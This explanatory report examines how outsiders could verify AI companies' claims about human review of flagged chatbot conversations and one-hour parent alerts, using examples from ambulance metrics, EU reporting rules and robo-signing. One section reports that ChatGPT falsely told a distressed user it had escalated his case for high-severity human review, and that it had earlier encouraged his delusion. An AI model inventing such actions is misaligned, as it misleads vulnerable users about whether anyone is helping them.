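# Verifying AI companies' claims about human review and response times

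## What do AI companies promise about human review and response times?

Companies that run AI chatbots search conversations for signs of danger, such as a user who talks about suicide or describes plans for an attack. They use software to screen the conversations first because there are far too many for staff to read. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its employees then review what the software flags and decide whether to warn a parent, close the account or inform the police. It says it hopes to warn parents of teenagers within an hour.

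OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building special protections for teenagers. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the announcement followed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as an enabler before he took his own life. OpenAI's promises about human review and response times are part of that effort and a parallel one on threats of violence. Outsiders can see very little of what happens between a teenager's message and the alert on a parent's phone.

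### The path of a flagged conversation

The fullest account of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), a post mainly about violence against others. The process starts with a classifier, an automated system that scans for conversations that look dangerous. OpenAI also uses other tools, including blocklists, AI models that reason about a case before assessing it, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. When one of these systems identifies a conversation as possibly dangerous, it flags it for review by a person. Nobody at the company reads an unflagged conversation by this route, however alarming it may be, and a promise to review flagged material does not cover it.

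A flagged conversation then waits for someone to open it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says the company routes the conversations of users who plan to harm others to "specialized pipelines", where a small team reads them. The April 2026 post doesn't give waiting times or describe the order in which reviewers take cases. Reviewers can mark a case as "deprioritized", which suggests some kind of ranked queue.

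In human review, a person then reads the flagged material and decides what to do about it. People disagree about how much the person must read for it to count as human review. OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies and restricts their access to user data. Reviewers are supposed to look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time because, according to OpenAI, automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance."

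The reviewer can dismiss the flag or escalate the case for closer review. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans all of the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. In a limited number of cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI refers the user to the police or another authority. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible, so it can refer a user who hasn't specified a target, means and time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

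Conversations about self-harm go through a similar process but usually end differently. If a flag is confirmed, the company can notify a parent or a contact the user has chosen. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. A month later it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

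A reviewer can also dismiss any flag. When that happens, parents aren't told and police have no record, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer dismissed the flag, the reviewer never opened it, or the classifier never raised it.

### How OpenAI's promises grew

The first promise to parents had no deadline. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (September 29, 2025) announced that parents could link their account to a teenager's and that the company would warn them of possible self-harm. If its systems detected potential harm, OpenAI wrote, "a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation". If the team saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI would contact the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless they had opted out. The company acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but said it preferred that to staying silent.

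Platformer's newsletter column *ChatGPT adds parental controls* added that the reviewers were full-time employees and that no other chatbot maker had yet introduced such alerts. The column was based partly on an interview with Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young users.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, published on May 7, 2026, includes a target time for human review. Trusted Contact is an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. When automated systems detect such a risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no details of the chat. OpenAI promised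 that "every notification undergoes trained human review before it is sent", but it gave the review time only as a goal: "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour."

OpenAI made stronger promises in August 2026, when it was about to release ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot that it applies by default to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software judges to be under 18. It was also extending parents' alerts to conversations about eating disorders. "All flagged content is reviewed by full-time OpenAI employees", Jonas told Engadget, and this happens before any parent is notified. She added, "we aim to notify parents within an hour of the prompt." In a later CNN interview, she said the company had the workforce and the capacity to do both.

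The May and August statements commit the company to different things, though they sound alike. In May OpenAI promised that a person would check every notification before it went out. It could keep that promise while leaving many flags unread, because an unread flag produces no notification. Jonas's August statement, taken literally, means that somebody reads everything the systems flag, which rules out unread flags.

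The hour's scope has also changed. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI strives to complete a review within the hour, but it did not say when the hour begins. For parents, the hour runs from the teenager's prompt to the notification, so it includes detecting the problem, waiting for a review, reviewing the conversation and sending the notification. This makes the target much harder to meet but much easier for a family to understand.

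A full response-time claim would state what share of cases the company handles within the stated time. Neither statement about an hour does this, and "strive" and "aim" describe only an intention. If OpenAI alerted half of the parents after three hours, Jonas's words about the hour could still be true. Her sentence about full-time employees, however, describes what the company already does, so it is either true or false.

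### The help page

OpenAI is more guarded in its instructions for parents than in its interviews. Its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, says that safety notifications "are not real-time monitoring" and "may not identify every concern". The page gives no target time for sending an alert. Strictly speaking, none of this contradicts Jonas, because an alert that arrives after 50 minutes is not real-time monitoring, and a concern that the classifier misses was never flagged content. But parents who saw the CNN interview would probably have different expectations from those who read the help page.

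Since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). On its help page, OpenAI confirms that trained reviewers assess concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before it sends a notification. For these deactivations it says only that "review processes" may differ, without saying how. Perhaps a different team reviews them, or perhaps software closes some accounts before a person looks. This qualification is harder to reconcile with what Jonas said in August, because she made no such exception even though the new alerts had begun a month earlier.

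Other limits on the page narrow the set of families to whom the promise applies:

- Only a parent with a linked account receives anything, and the teenager can undo the link at any time, although the parent then gets a message about it.
- After a family links its accounts, it may take "up to a few hours" before OpenAI can send alerts at all.
- Alerts about disordered eating cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, two other OpenAI products that a teenager may be using.

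Engadget asked OpenAI what it does when it flags an unlinked account for harmful prompts about eating disorders, but the company did not give a clear answer. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature, which is for adults, is "not an emergency service" and not a crisis response system.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

So far OpenAI has published one figure on how often its reviews of possible violence lead to police referrals. On October 30, 2026, it wrote that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, found that the post gives no breakdown by country or agency, no number of arrests or charges, no earlier quarter for comparison and no total number of users or conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the post doesn't count banned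 or paused accounts. Without a total, readers can't tell whether reviewers refer nearly every serious case or hardly any. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI reviews or refers cases.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories in support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt through his lawyer. According to the story, as Rijo summarizes it, the authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13, which puts his arrest around June 20. If those dates are right, OpenAI made the referral before the third quarter began, so this example is not among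 the 200.

OpenAI is more exact elsewhere. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026 to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. For the same months, it lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, 146 other requests for content and 620 for data other than content. These figures differ from police referrals over violence, which OpenAI makes on its own judgment, but they show that it can publish exact counts of its dealings with authorities.

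OpenAI may disclose more in its Community Safety Report. It plans to publish the first edition in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months after that. It has promised to explain how it detects, investigates and responds to violence and similar problems, and to include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but it has not listed the metrics. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to breaking referrals down by country or reporting the number of bans, and that its promise to share "meaningful findings" lets OpenAI decide what is meaningful.

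Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had already told Engadget in August that he wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each case on average. Testing the promise to parents would also require knowing the time between prompt and notification. OpenAI has not committed to including any of these figures in the report.

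### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from press reports. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

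About six weeks later, early on a Saturday morning, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to press accounts of her arrest report, an automated system at Anthropic flagged the messages, they went to human reviewers because of their severity, and the company then contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

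The sequence is much the same as OpenAI's, with a message being flagged, read by a person and then referred. Brinsa could not find a published rule behind it. He writes that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not "who does it, how fast, against what threshold". In the San Francisco case, more than three and a half days passed between the message and the call to the police, and a spokesperson described this as the safeguards process "working as intended". Without a published response time for comparison, an outsider can't say whether that was slow. It is also not known how much of the delay came before the flag, how much between the flag and a person reading the message, and how much while people were deciding what to do. The case does provide the times of both the message and the referral, which OpenAI's statistics lack.

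### When the chatbot makes the promise

A company's chatbot can also produce false statements about human review. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user who spent nearly a month in a delusion that the chatbot encouraged. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes what happened when Brooks came out of the delusion and wanted to warn OpenAI.

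ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks questioned this, the chatbot said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, he asked for the status of his report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident."

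None of this had any basis, because ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a reviewer or see whether the automated systems had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email. When Brooks himself wrote to the company's support team, the replies covered matters such as how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

OpenAI had no such policy and never announced such a feature. But the user believed for a time that someone was looking into his case, so for him the effect was that of a broken promise. It also means that a chatbot's own statement is worthless as evidence that a review took place. Real and invented notices have become harder to tell apart since OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, because ChatGPT now shows some users a genuine notice that OpenAI may alert the person they have named. An invented notice could appear in the same window and in much the same words.

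### Why families care, and why they cannot look

A parent who expects an alert within an hour is likely to take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Silence may also mean that the classifier missed the conversation, that a reviewer judged it harmless, that it is still waiting in the queue, or that the teenager has started a second account. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family-advice organization Common Sense Media, warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that alerts that fail too often or come too late may give parents "a false sense of safety". The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, describes tests in which explicit talk of suicide on newly linked accounts brought no alert.

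Trusting these promises can also cause harm. A parent who relies on the alerts may watch less closely, and a user who believes a person has read his message may not look for help elsewhere.

Families cannot check these claims by reading the conversations, partly to protect teenagers, who tell chatbots things they would not tell their parents. Platformer gives the example of a queer teenager whose suicidal thoughts are related to an unsupportive family. Showing the family the exact words could make things worse. OpenAI therefore gives parents no transcript, even after an alert, and its support staff cannot provide one on request. For the same privacy reasons, journalists and researchers have no right to read strangers' conversations to count how many should have led to a warning.

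People with a direct stake in a case may see only part of it. According to Rijo, the Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his client's queries without ChatGPT's replies. In September 2025, parents could ask OpenAI for the time stamps of their child's conversations, according to Platformer, but the help page of October 2026 doesn't mention this. With a time stamp, a parent could compare when the message was sent with when the alert arrived. The times in between, when the classifier raised the flag and when a reviewer opened it, are in OpenAI's own logs.

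## What would have to be true for such a promise to hold?

An auditor could use the times in those logs to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise, but only once the company has said which times to compare. The strongest version of the promise is that a person reviews every flag within an hour. To check it, an auditor would first need to know which cases it covers, what counts as a review, and when the hour starts and stops. The company would also have to say what share of cases must meet the limit, over what period, and which cases it excludes.

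Ambulance services have had to settle the same points. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) sets out the rules for measuring ambulance response times in England. It runs to 35 pages, and many of its rules deal with problems that a company reviewing flags would also face.

### Which cases count

A promise about review can cover flags, notifications or accounts. OpenAI's promise about Trusted Contact covers only notifications, so OpenAI could leave flags unread without breaking it, and a company with a single reviewer could keep it.

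Counting flags and counting accounts can also give very different results. Suppose one teenager's conversation sets off ten flags, which a reviewer closes together after 20 minutes, while another teenager's only flag waits until the next day. The company has then reviewed 91% of flags within an hour, but has done so for only half of the teenagers. Official rules differ on whether to combine repeat reports. NHS England counts several calls about one incident as one incident. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets reporting rules for online services, requires a company that receives two notices about the same video to report two. Either rule can work if the company states it and keeps to it.

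Exclusions need the same care. A company can reasonably leave out accounts that its own staff use for testing. OpenAI's help page implies some larger exclusions, such as the first few hours after a family links its accounts. Even the NHS rulebook has a gap, because its response times cover only incidents where help reached the scene. If an overstretched service gives a caller neither an ambulance nor advice by phone, the call isn't counted as an incident at all.

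### When the clock starts and stops

OpenAI counts its hour for parents from the teenager's prompt, but a company could also count from when the classifier raises the flag or when the case enters the review queue. Suppose the software scans and flags a message 50 minutes after the teenager sends it, the flag takes another five minutes to reach the queue, and a reviewer decides 20 minutes later. The case takes 75 minutes from the prompt, 25 from the flag and 20 from the queue. Only the time from the prompt, which is the wait the family experiences, exceeds a one-hour limit.

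A conversation may become alarming gradually, so it isn't always clear which prompt the hour should start from. If it starts from the last message the classifier processed before flagging the conversation, a classifier that flags it at the fortieth worrying message looks as fast as one that flags it at the first.

For the most urgent calls, NHS England starts the clock at the earliest of three events: a call handler codes the call, the service assigns a vehicle, or 30 seconds pass after the call connects. Slow call handling can delay the start by 30 seconds at most. For less urgent calls, the cap is 240 seconds. A company that thinks starting the clock at the prompt is too strict could use a similar cap. For example, it could start the clock at the flag or five minutes after the prompt, whichever comes first.

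NHS England also restarts the clock when a clinician's assessment moves a patient into a more urgent category. That makes sense for ambulances, because the patient's condition may have changed. But if a company restarted the clock in a review queue whenever a first reviewer passed a case to a specialist, each of them could hold it for 50 minutes and the company would still report that it had met the limit.

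The one-hour clock could stop when a reviewer opens the case, finishes reading it or records a decision, or when the company sends the message or the parent receives it. Opening a case takes a second and doesn't settle whether to notify the parent. NHS England has a comparable rule for patients who need an ambulance to take them to hospital. Outside the most urgent category, the clock runs until the right type of vehicle arrives, so that services don't send a lone responder "simply to stop the response time clock". For a flag, the nearest equivalent is to stop the clock when the reviewer records a decision or, if the decision is to notify the parent, when the company sends the notification. Receipt matters more to a parent, but a phone may be off or an email may go to spam, so the time of sending is the last one the company can always record.

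Some records will lack a time. NHS England publishes a separate count of hospital handovers with no recorded time, which lets readers judge how much is missing. But if nobody recorded when a call connected, the service counts the wait as zero seconds, which makes the average wait look shorter. A company that promises to respond within an hour should count a missing time as a missed deadline, or it will benefit from poor records.

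### An invented example with 1,000 flags

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's classifier raises 1,000 flags in a month. Software closes 500 of them immediately, without human review. Reviewers decide 300 within an hour and another 100 after two days. The remaining 100 have been open for ten days when the company compiles its figures. The company sends 100 notifications, all from the 300 reviews completed within an hour.

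| What the company might say | Calculation | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| "We review every notification before we send it." | 100 of 100 notifications | True |
| "Our median review time is under an hour." | 300 of 400 finished reviews took less than an hour | True |
| "We finish 75% of our reviews within an hour." | 300 of 400 finished reviews | True |
| "We resolve 80% of flags within an hour." | 500 closed by software plus 300 by people, of 1,000 | True |
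| "A person reviews every flag." | 400 of 1,000 flags | False (40%) |
| "A person reviews every flag within an hour." | 300 of 1,000 flags | False (30%) |

Anyone who read only the first four statements would probably think the system worked well, although nobody had read 600 of the flags. The percentages differ because the company divides by a different population each time, and companies rarely say which one in press statements.

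Companies do let software make some decisions. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes a system that automatically warns users who break the company's rules and may close the accounts of repeat offenders. The report doesn't describe software dismissing flags about self-harm, and Lauren Jonas's statement that employees review all flagged content would rule that out.

### Medians, percentiles and open cases

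The median is the time within which half of the cases are finished. When the company's 400 finished reviews are ordered from fastest to slowest, the median falls between the 200th and the 201st, which both took less than an hour. The median would be the same if the slowest 100 had taken two months. Across all 1,000 flags, the time to human review has no median, because people reviewed fewer than half of them.

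The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of cases are finished. Here it is two days, the time taken by the 380th review in the line. The company could report a median of under an hour and a 95th percentile of two days from the same reviews. NHS England sets two standards for ambulance response times for this reason. In the most urgent category, the average should be no more than seven minutes and the 90th percentile no more than 15, so a service can't make up for very late ambulances with many quick ones.

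The most direct test of a one-hour promise is the share within the limit, which is the number of cases finished in time divided by all the cases the promise covers. Under the EU's revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech, companies commit to reviewing at least 50% of notices from designated organizations within 24 hours, according to the European Commission. This is a proper response-time claim because it specifies a population, a share and a limit. But it is weak, because it only requires a median of 24 hours or less and sets no limit for the slower half.

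Open cases complicate any average review time. A company that counts only finished cases looks faster when it abandons the difficult ones. Suppose each of the 300 quick reviews in the example took 30 minutes. The average over the 400 finished reviews is then about 12 hours. If the company adds the 100 open flags at the ten days they have waited so far, the average rises to about 58 hours, and it will keep rising until someone closes them. If reviewers had never looked at the 100 slow cases either, the average over finished reviews would have been only 30 minutes.

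Statisticians call an open flag "censored", because they know only the minimum time it will take, and they have methods for including such flags in estimates of medians and percentiles. Calculating the share of flags closed within an hour needs no special method, because a flag still open after an hour has missed the limit.

The EU's rules are looser. Companies must publish the median time they take to act on a notice, but they may leave out notices on which they decided not to act, which could exclude many of them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test in which researchers reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form and nearly always got no response. A median based only on notices that led to action would include at most one of those 20 reports.

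OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* discloses further problems with the company's published medians. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. If two subcategories had ten notices each, with medians of one and two hours, and a third had 980 notices with a median of 100 hours, this method would give two hours for the whole category. Weighting by the number of notices, as NHS England does with incidents when it combines percentiles from several areas, would give about 98 hours. OpenAI also reports medians of up to 30 minutes as "0 Hours". If it rounds other figures the same way, "1 hour" could mean anything from about 30 to 90 minutes, which is too imprecise to check a one-hour limit.

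These medians concern notices from users and other outsiders. When OpenAI's own classifier raises a flag, any restriction that follows counts as moderation on the company's own initiative, and the EU's template for that has no column for time. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with stricter rules. Very large search engines must report every six months, but they use the same template, so the gap will remain.

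### Targets and results

OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour. Because this is a target, a slow month doesn't make it false. An auditor could check a published result, such as "In June we notified 93% of parents within an hour", against the company's records, but OpenAI has published none. The target comes from what Jonas told reporters and doesn't appear in the launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

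Targets are still useful if the company publishes results against them. A target needs to state both a time limit and the share of alerts that must meet it. Without the share, nobody can say whether a month in which 70% of alerts arrived on time was a success.

### Three questions in one promise

Parents can rely on a one-hour alert only if the classifier catches the dangerous conversation, someone reviews the flag in time, and the reviewer makes the right decision. A response-time claim covers only the second of these conditions.

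Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media raised the first condition when he asked, in Engadget's report, whether anyone should trust the classifiers that determine what reviewers see. The usual measure is recall, the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags. A company with a recall of 50% could review every flag within minutes and still miss half of the dangerous conversations. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to read a sample of unflagged conversations to find what the classifier missed. Precision, the share of flags that concern a dangerous conversation, is easier to measure because reviewers read those conversations anyway. The EU template includes both measures, but for content that software removes automatically, so a classifier that only sends cases to reviewers may fall outside it.

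Quick decisions can also be wrong. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* gives figures for hate speech that the monitoring group digiQ reported as an ordinary user would. TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess the notices, yet nearly 80% of the content stayed online, including incitement to violence. Facebook's median for illegal content was 41 days, so TikTok would look far better if the two were judged on speed alone.

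A company can improve its response times by doing worse on the other two questions. Reviewers who dismiss cases after a glance will clear the queue faster. A less sensitive classifier also helps. If the invented company set its classifier to raise only as many flags as its staff could review within an hour, the share reviewed in that time would rise from 30% to 100%, but some teenagers in danger would no longer be flagged. Readers therefore need to see the number of flags and the error rates next to any response time.

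### A claim an auditor could test

A testable version of the promise to parents might read as follows. The dates and the 95% are only examples.

> From January 1 to June 30, 2027, our systems flagged [number] cases of possible self-harm or disordered eating on teenagers' accounts linked to a parent. In at least 95% of these cases, a trained employee read the flagged exchange and recorded a decision within 60 minutes of the message that triggered the flag. If the employee decided to notify the parent, we count the case as on time only if we also sent the notification within those 60 minutes. We treat flags on the same account within one hour as one case and time it from the first. We count a case as late if software closed it, a time is missing or it was still open after 60 minutes. We left out only our own test accounts and accounts linked for less than three hours.

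The company would have to publish some data beside it:

- the number of flags, cases and accounts, and how many cases people closed, software closed or nobody closed
- the number of cases that reviewers dismissed, escalated or turned into notifications
- the median, the 95th percentile and the share within an hour, with separate times from prompt to flag, flag to decision, and decision to notification
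- the number and age of open cases, the number with missing times, and the number it left out for each reason
- results for each week, and for nights and weekends
- any change to the classifier or the definitions during the period
- estimates of recall and of wrong decisions, with the method behind them

The weekly results matter because a six-month figure can hide a breakdown. If flags arrived evenly, a company could miss the limit for every flag for nine days in a row and still reach 95%. These data would not reveal what any teenager wrote, although the company might need to merge very small groups.

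Agreed definitions don't guarantee good data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that eight large platforms filed on the EU's common template, and compares them with the platforms' entries in an EU database of individual moderation decisions. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X, which must file its decisions "without undue delay", took a median of 30.9 days to file them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Outsiders could spot that error because the Dutch population is public, but they have no comparable figure for checking a company's count of its own flags.

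## What counts as human review, and could the reviewers keep up?

An outsider with an accurate count of flags would still need to know what the company treats as a review. An employee can open a case and click a button without reading it, and the log will still record a human decision. US insurers and mortgage lenders have had staff sign off on cases this way on a very large scale.

Some people read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Someone reading for that purpose isn't deciding whether to alert a parent, so this work shouldn't count towards a promise about reviewing flagged chats.

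### Signing without reading

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of the conditions Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

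Internal records showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes per claim, she would have needed about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Two Cigna members later sued the company in California, where insurers must investigate claims thoroughly and fairly. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says in its answer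 to the suit that it uses the technology to check coding.

Patients could not see any of this in their letters. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a signed letter saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. He appealed to Cigna and lost, but an outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. A parent who receives no alert is in an even weaker position, because they have no letter to appeal.

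The evidence against Cigna came largely from its own monthly scorecards, which listed how many cases each doctor had cleared. A similar list for an AI company's reviewers would be very useful to an auditor, who could divide each reviewer's working hours by their number of cases to find the most time they could have spent on an average case.

Mortgage lenders had done something similar with sworn statements. To foreclose on a home through the courts, a lender usually has to file an affidavit from someone who knows the facts of the loan. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, admitted under questioning by a Maine homeowner's lawyer that he signed affidavits without reading them in full. He signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one every working minute. The practice became known as robo-signing. Other large lenders did it too, and several suspended foreclosures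 while they checked their paperwork. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

### How regulators define real involvement

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company could get around the restriction by paying someone to click "approve", so regulators have set out what a person must contribute. The EU's data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must weigh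 up and interpret a recommendation, and must not apply it routinely.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question in a case against Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had to show what the employees had done but could not, which suggests that a company claiming human review should keep detailed records of it.

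It's unclear whether an alert to a parent is serious enough to fall under these rules, although closing an account might be. The tests are useful either way, but none specifies how long a reviewer should take or how often reviewers should disagree with the software, so two competent auditors could look at the same team and reach different conclusions.

### How people respond to a machine's recommendation

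A reviewer can read a case properly and still rely too much on the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that signalled when to act. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

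Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

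People don't always defer, though. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied staff at a US child welfare hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family. Of the three studies, this is perhaps the closest to reviewing flags, and it suggests that the information a reviewer sees matters a great deal.

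Automation bias would lead reviewers to send too many alerts, because the classifier has already marked the conversation as dangerous. But reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to expect them and miss a real danger, which is the worse error for a family relying on alerts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading conversations is a different task, but a reviewer who has dismissed 99 flags in a row could easily dismiss the hundredth out of habit.

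### Signs of real review in the records

An auditor can't observe a reviewer's attention directly, but could check five things in the company's records.

The time spent on each case is the easiest to measure, and it is useful if the auditor compares it with the length of the material. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a conversation of 2,400 words takes about ten minutes. If the log shows a decision after 20 seconds, the reviewer didn't read the whole conversation. That may be fine if a homework question about *Romeo and Juliet* triggered the flag. It would be more worrying if reviewers' times hardly changed with the length or seriousness of the case. The log can also overstate review time, for example when a reviewer leaves a case open during lunch.

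The log should also show which material the reviewer opened. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, but sometimes they can't read all of it. Allan Brooks's exchanges with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words, which would take about 70 hours to read. A reviewer would have to rely on searches, excerpts or a summary. If software chooses the excerpts, a reviewer checking an automated judgment might never see the message that would change the decision.

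A reviewer's authority to overrule depends on both written policy and practice. An auditor could ask whether reviewers can dismiss a flag or send an alert without a manager's permission, and how often managers reverse those decisions. Performance targets also matter, because even a reviewer with formal authority has a good reason not to use it on difficult cases if their pay depends on clearing 100 cases a day.

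The rate at which reviewers disagree with the classifier is harder to interpret. If they confirm every flag, they may be rubber-stamping, or the classifier may be excellent. To tell which, someone has to read a sample of flags carefully and work out what share are false alarms. If that share is 30%, reviewers who dismiss 2% of flags are confirming false alarms, while those who dismiss 80% are dismissing flags that were correct. Another option is to slip invented conversations with known answers into the queue. Airport security agencies do something like this, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to check whether screeners are paying attention.

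Finally, two reviewers can assess the same case without seeing each other's answers. The raw rate of agreement can be flattering when most cases are harmless. Suppose two people each read the same 100 flags. They both confirm five, both dismiss 85 and disagree on the other ten, so they agree on 90%. But each confirmed ten flags, and two people who each confirmed ten at random would agree 82% of the time by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

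(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is only moderate. Of the 15 flags that at least one of them thought worth acting on, they agreed on five. In the other ten cases, whether a parent heard anything would depend on who reviewed the case.

Some disagreement is unavoidable even among specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that mental health clinicians who rated the chatbot's answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Rating answers is a different task from judging whether a user is in danger, but a company that claimed near-perfect agreement among its reviewers would need to explain how they achieved it.

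### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers a company needs depends mainly on the number of flags and the time each one takes. To use invented figures, a company that receives 20,000 flags a day and spends five minutes on each needs about 1,667 hours of review time a day.

20,000 × 5 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours a day

If each reviewer does six productive hours in a shift, the company needs about 280 reviewers at work every day. Flags also arrive on weekends and holidays, so if each person works 230 days a year, the company has to employ about 440 reviewers, plus managers, trainers and specialists who take difficult cases.

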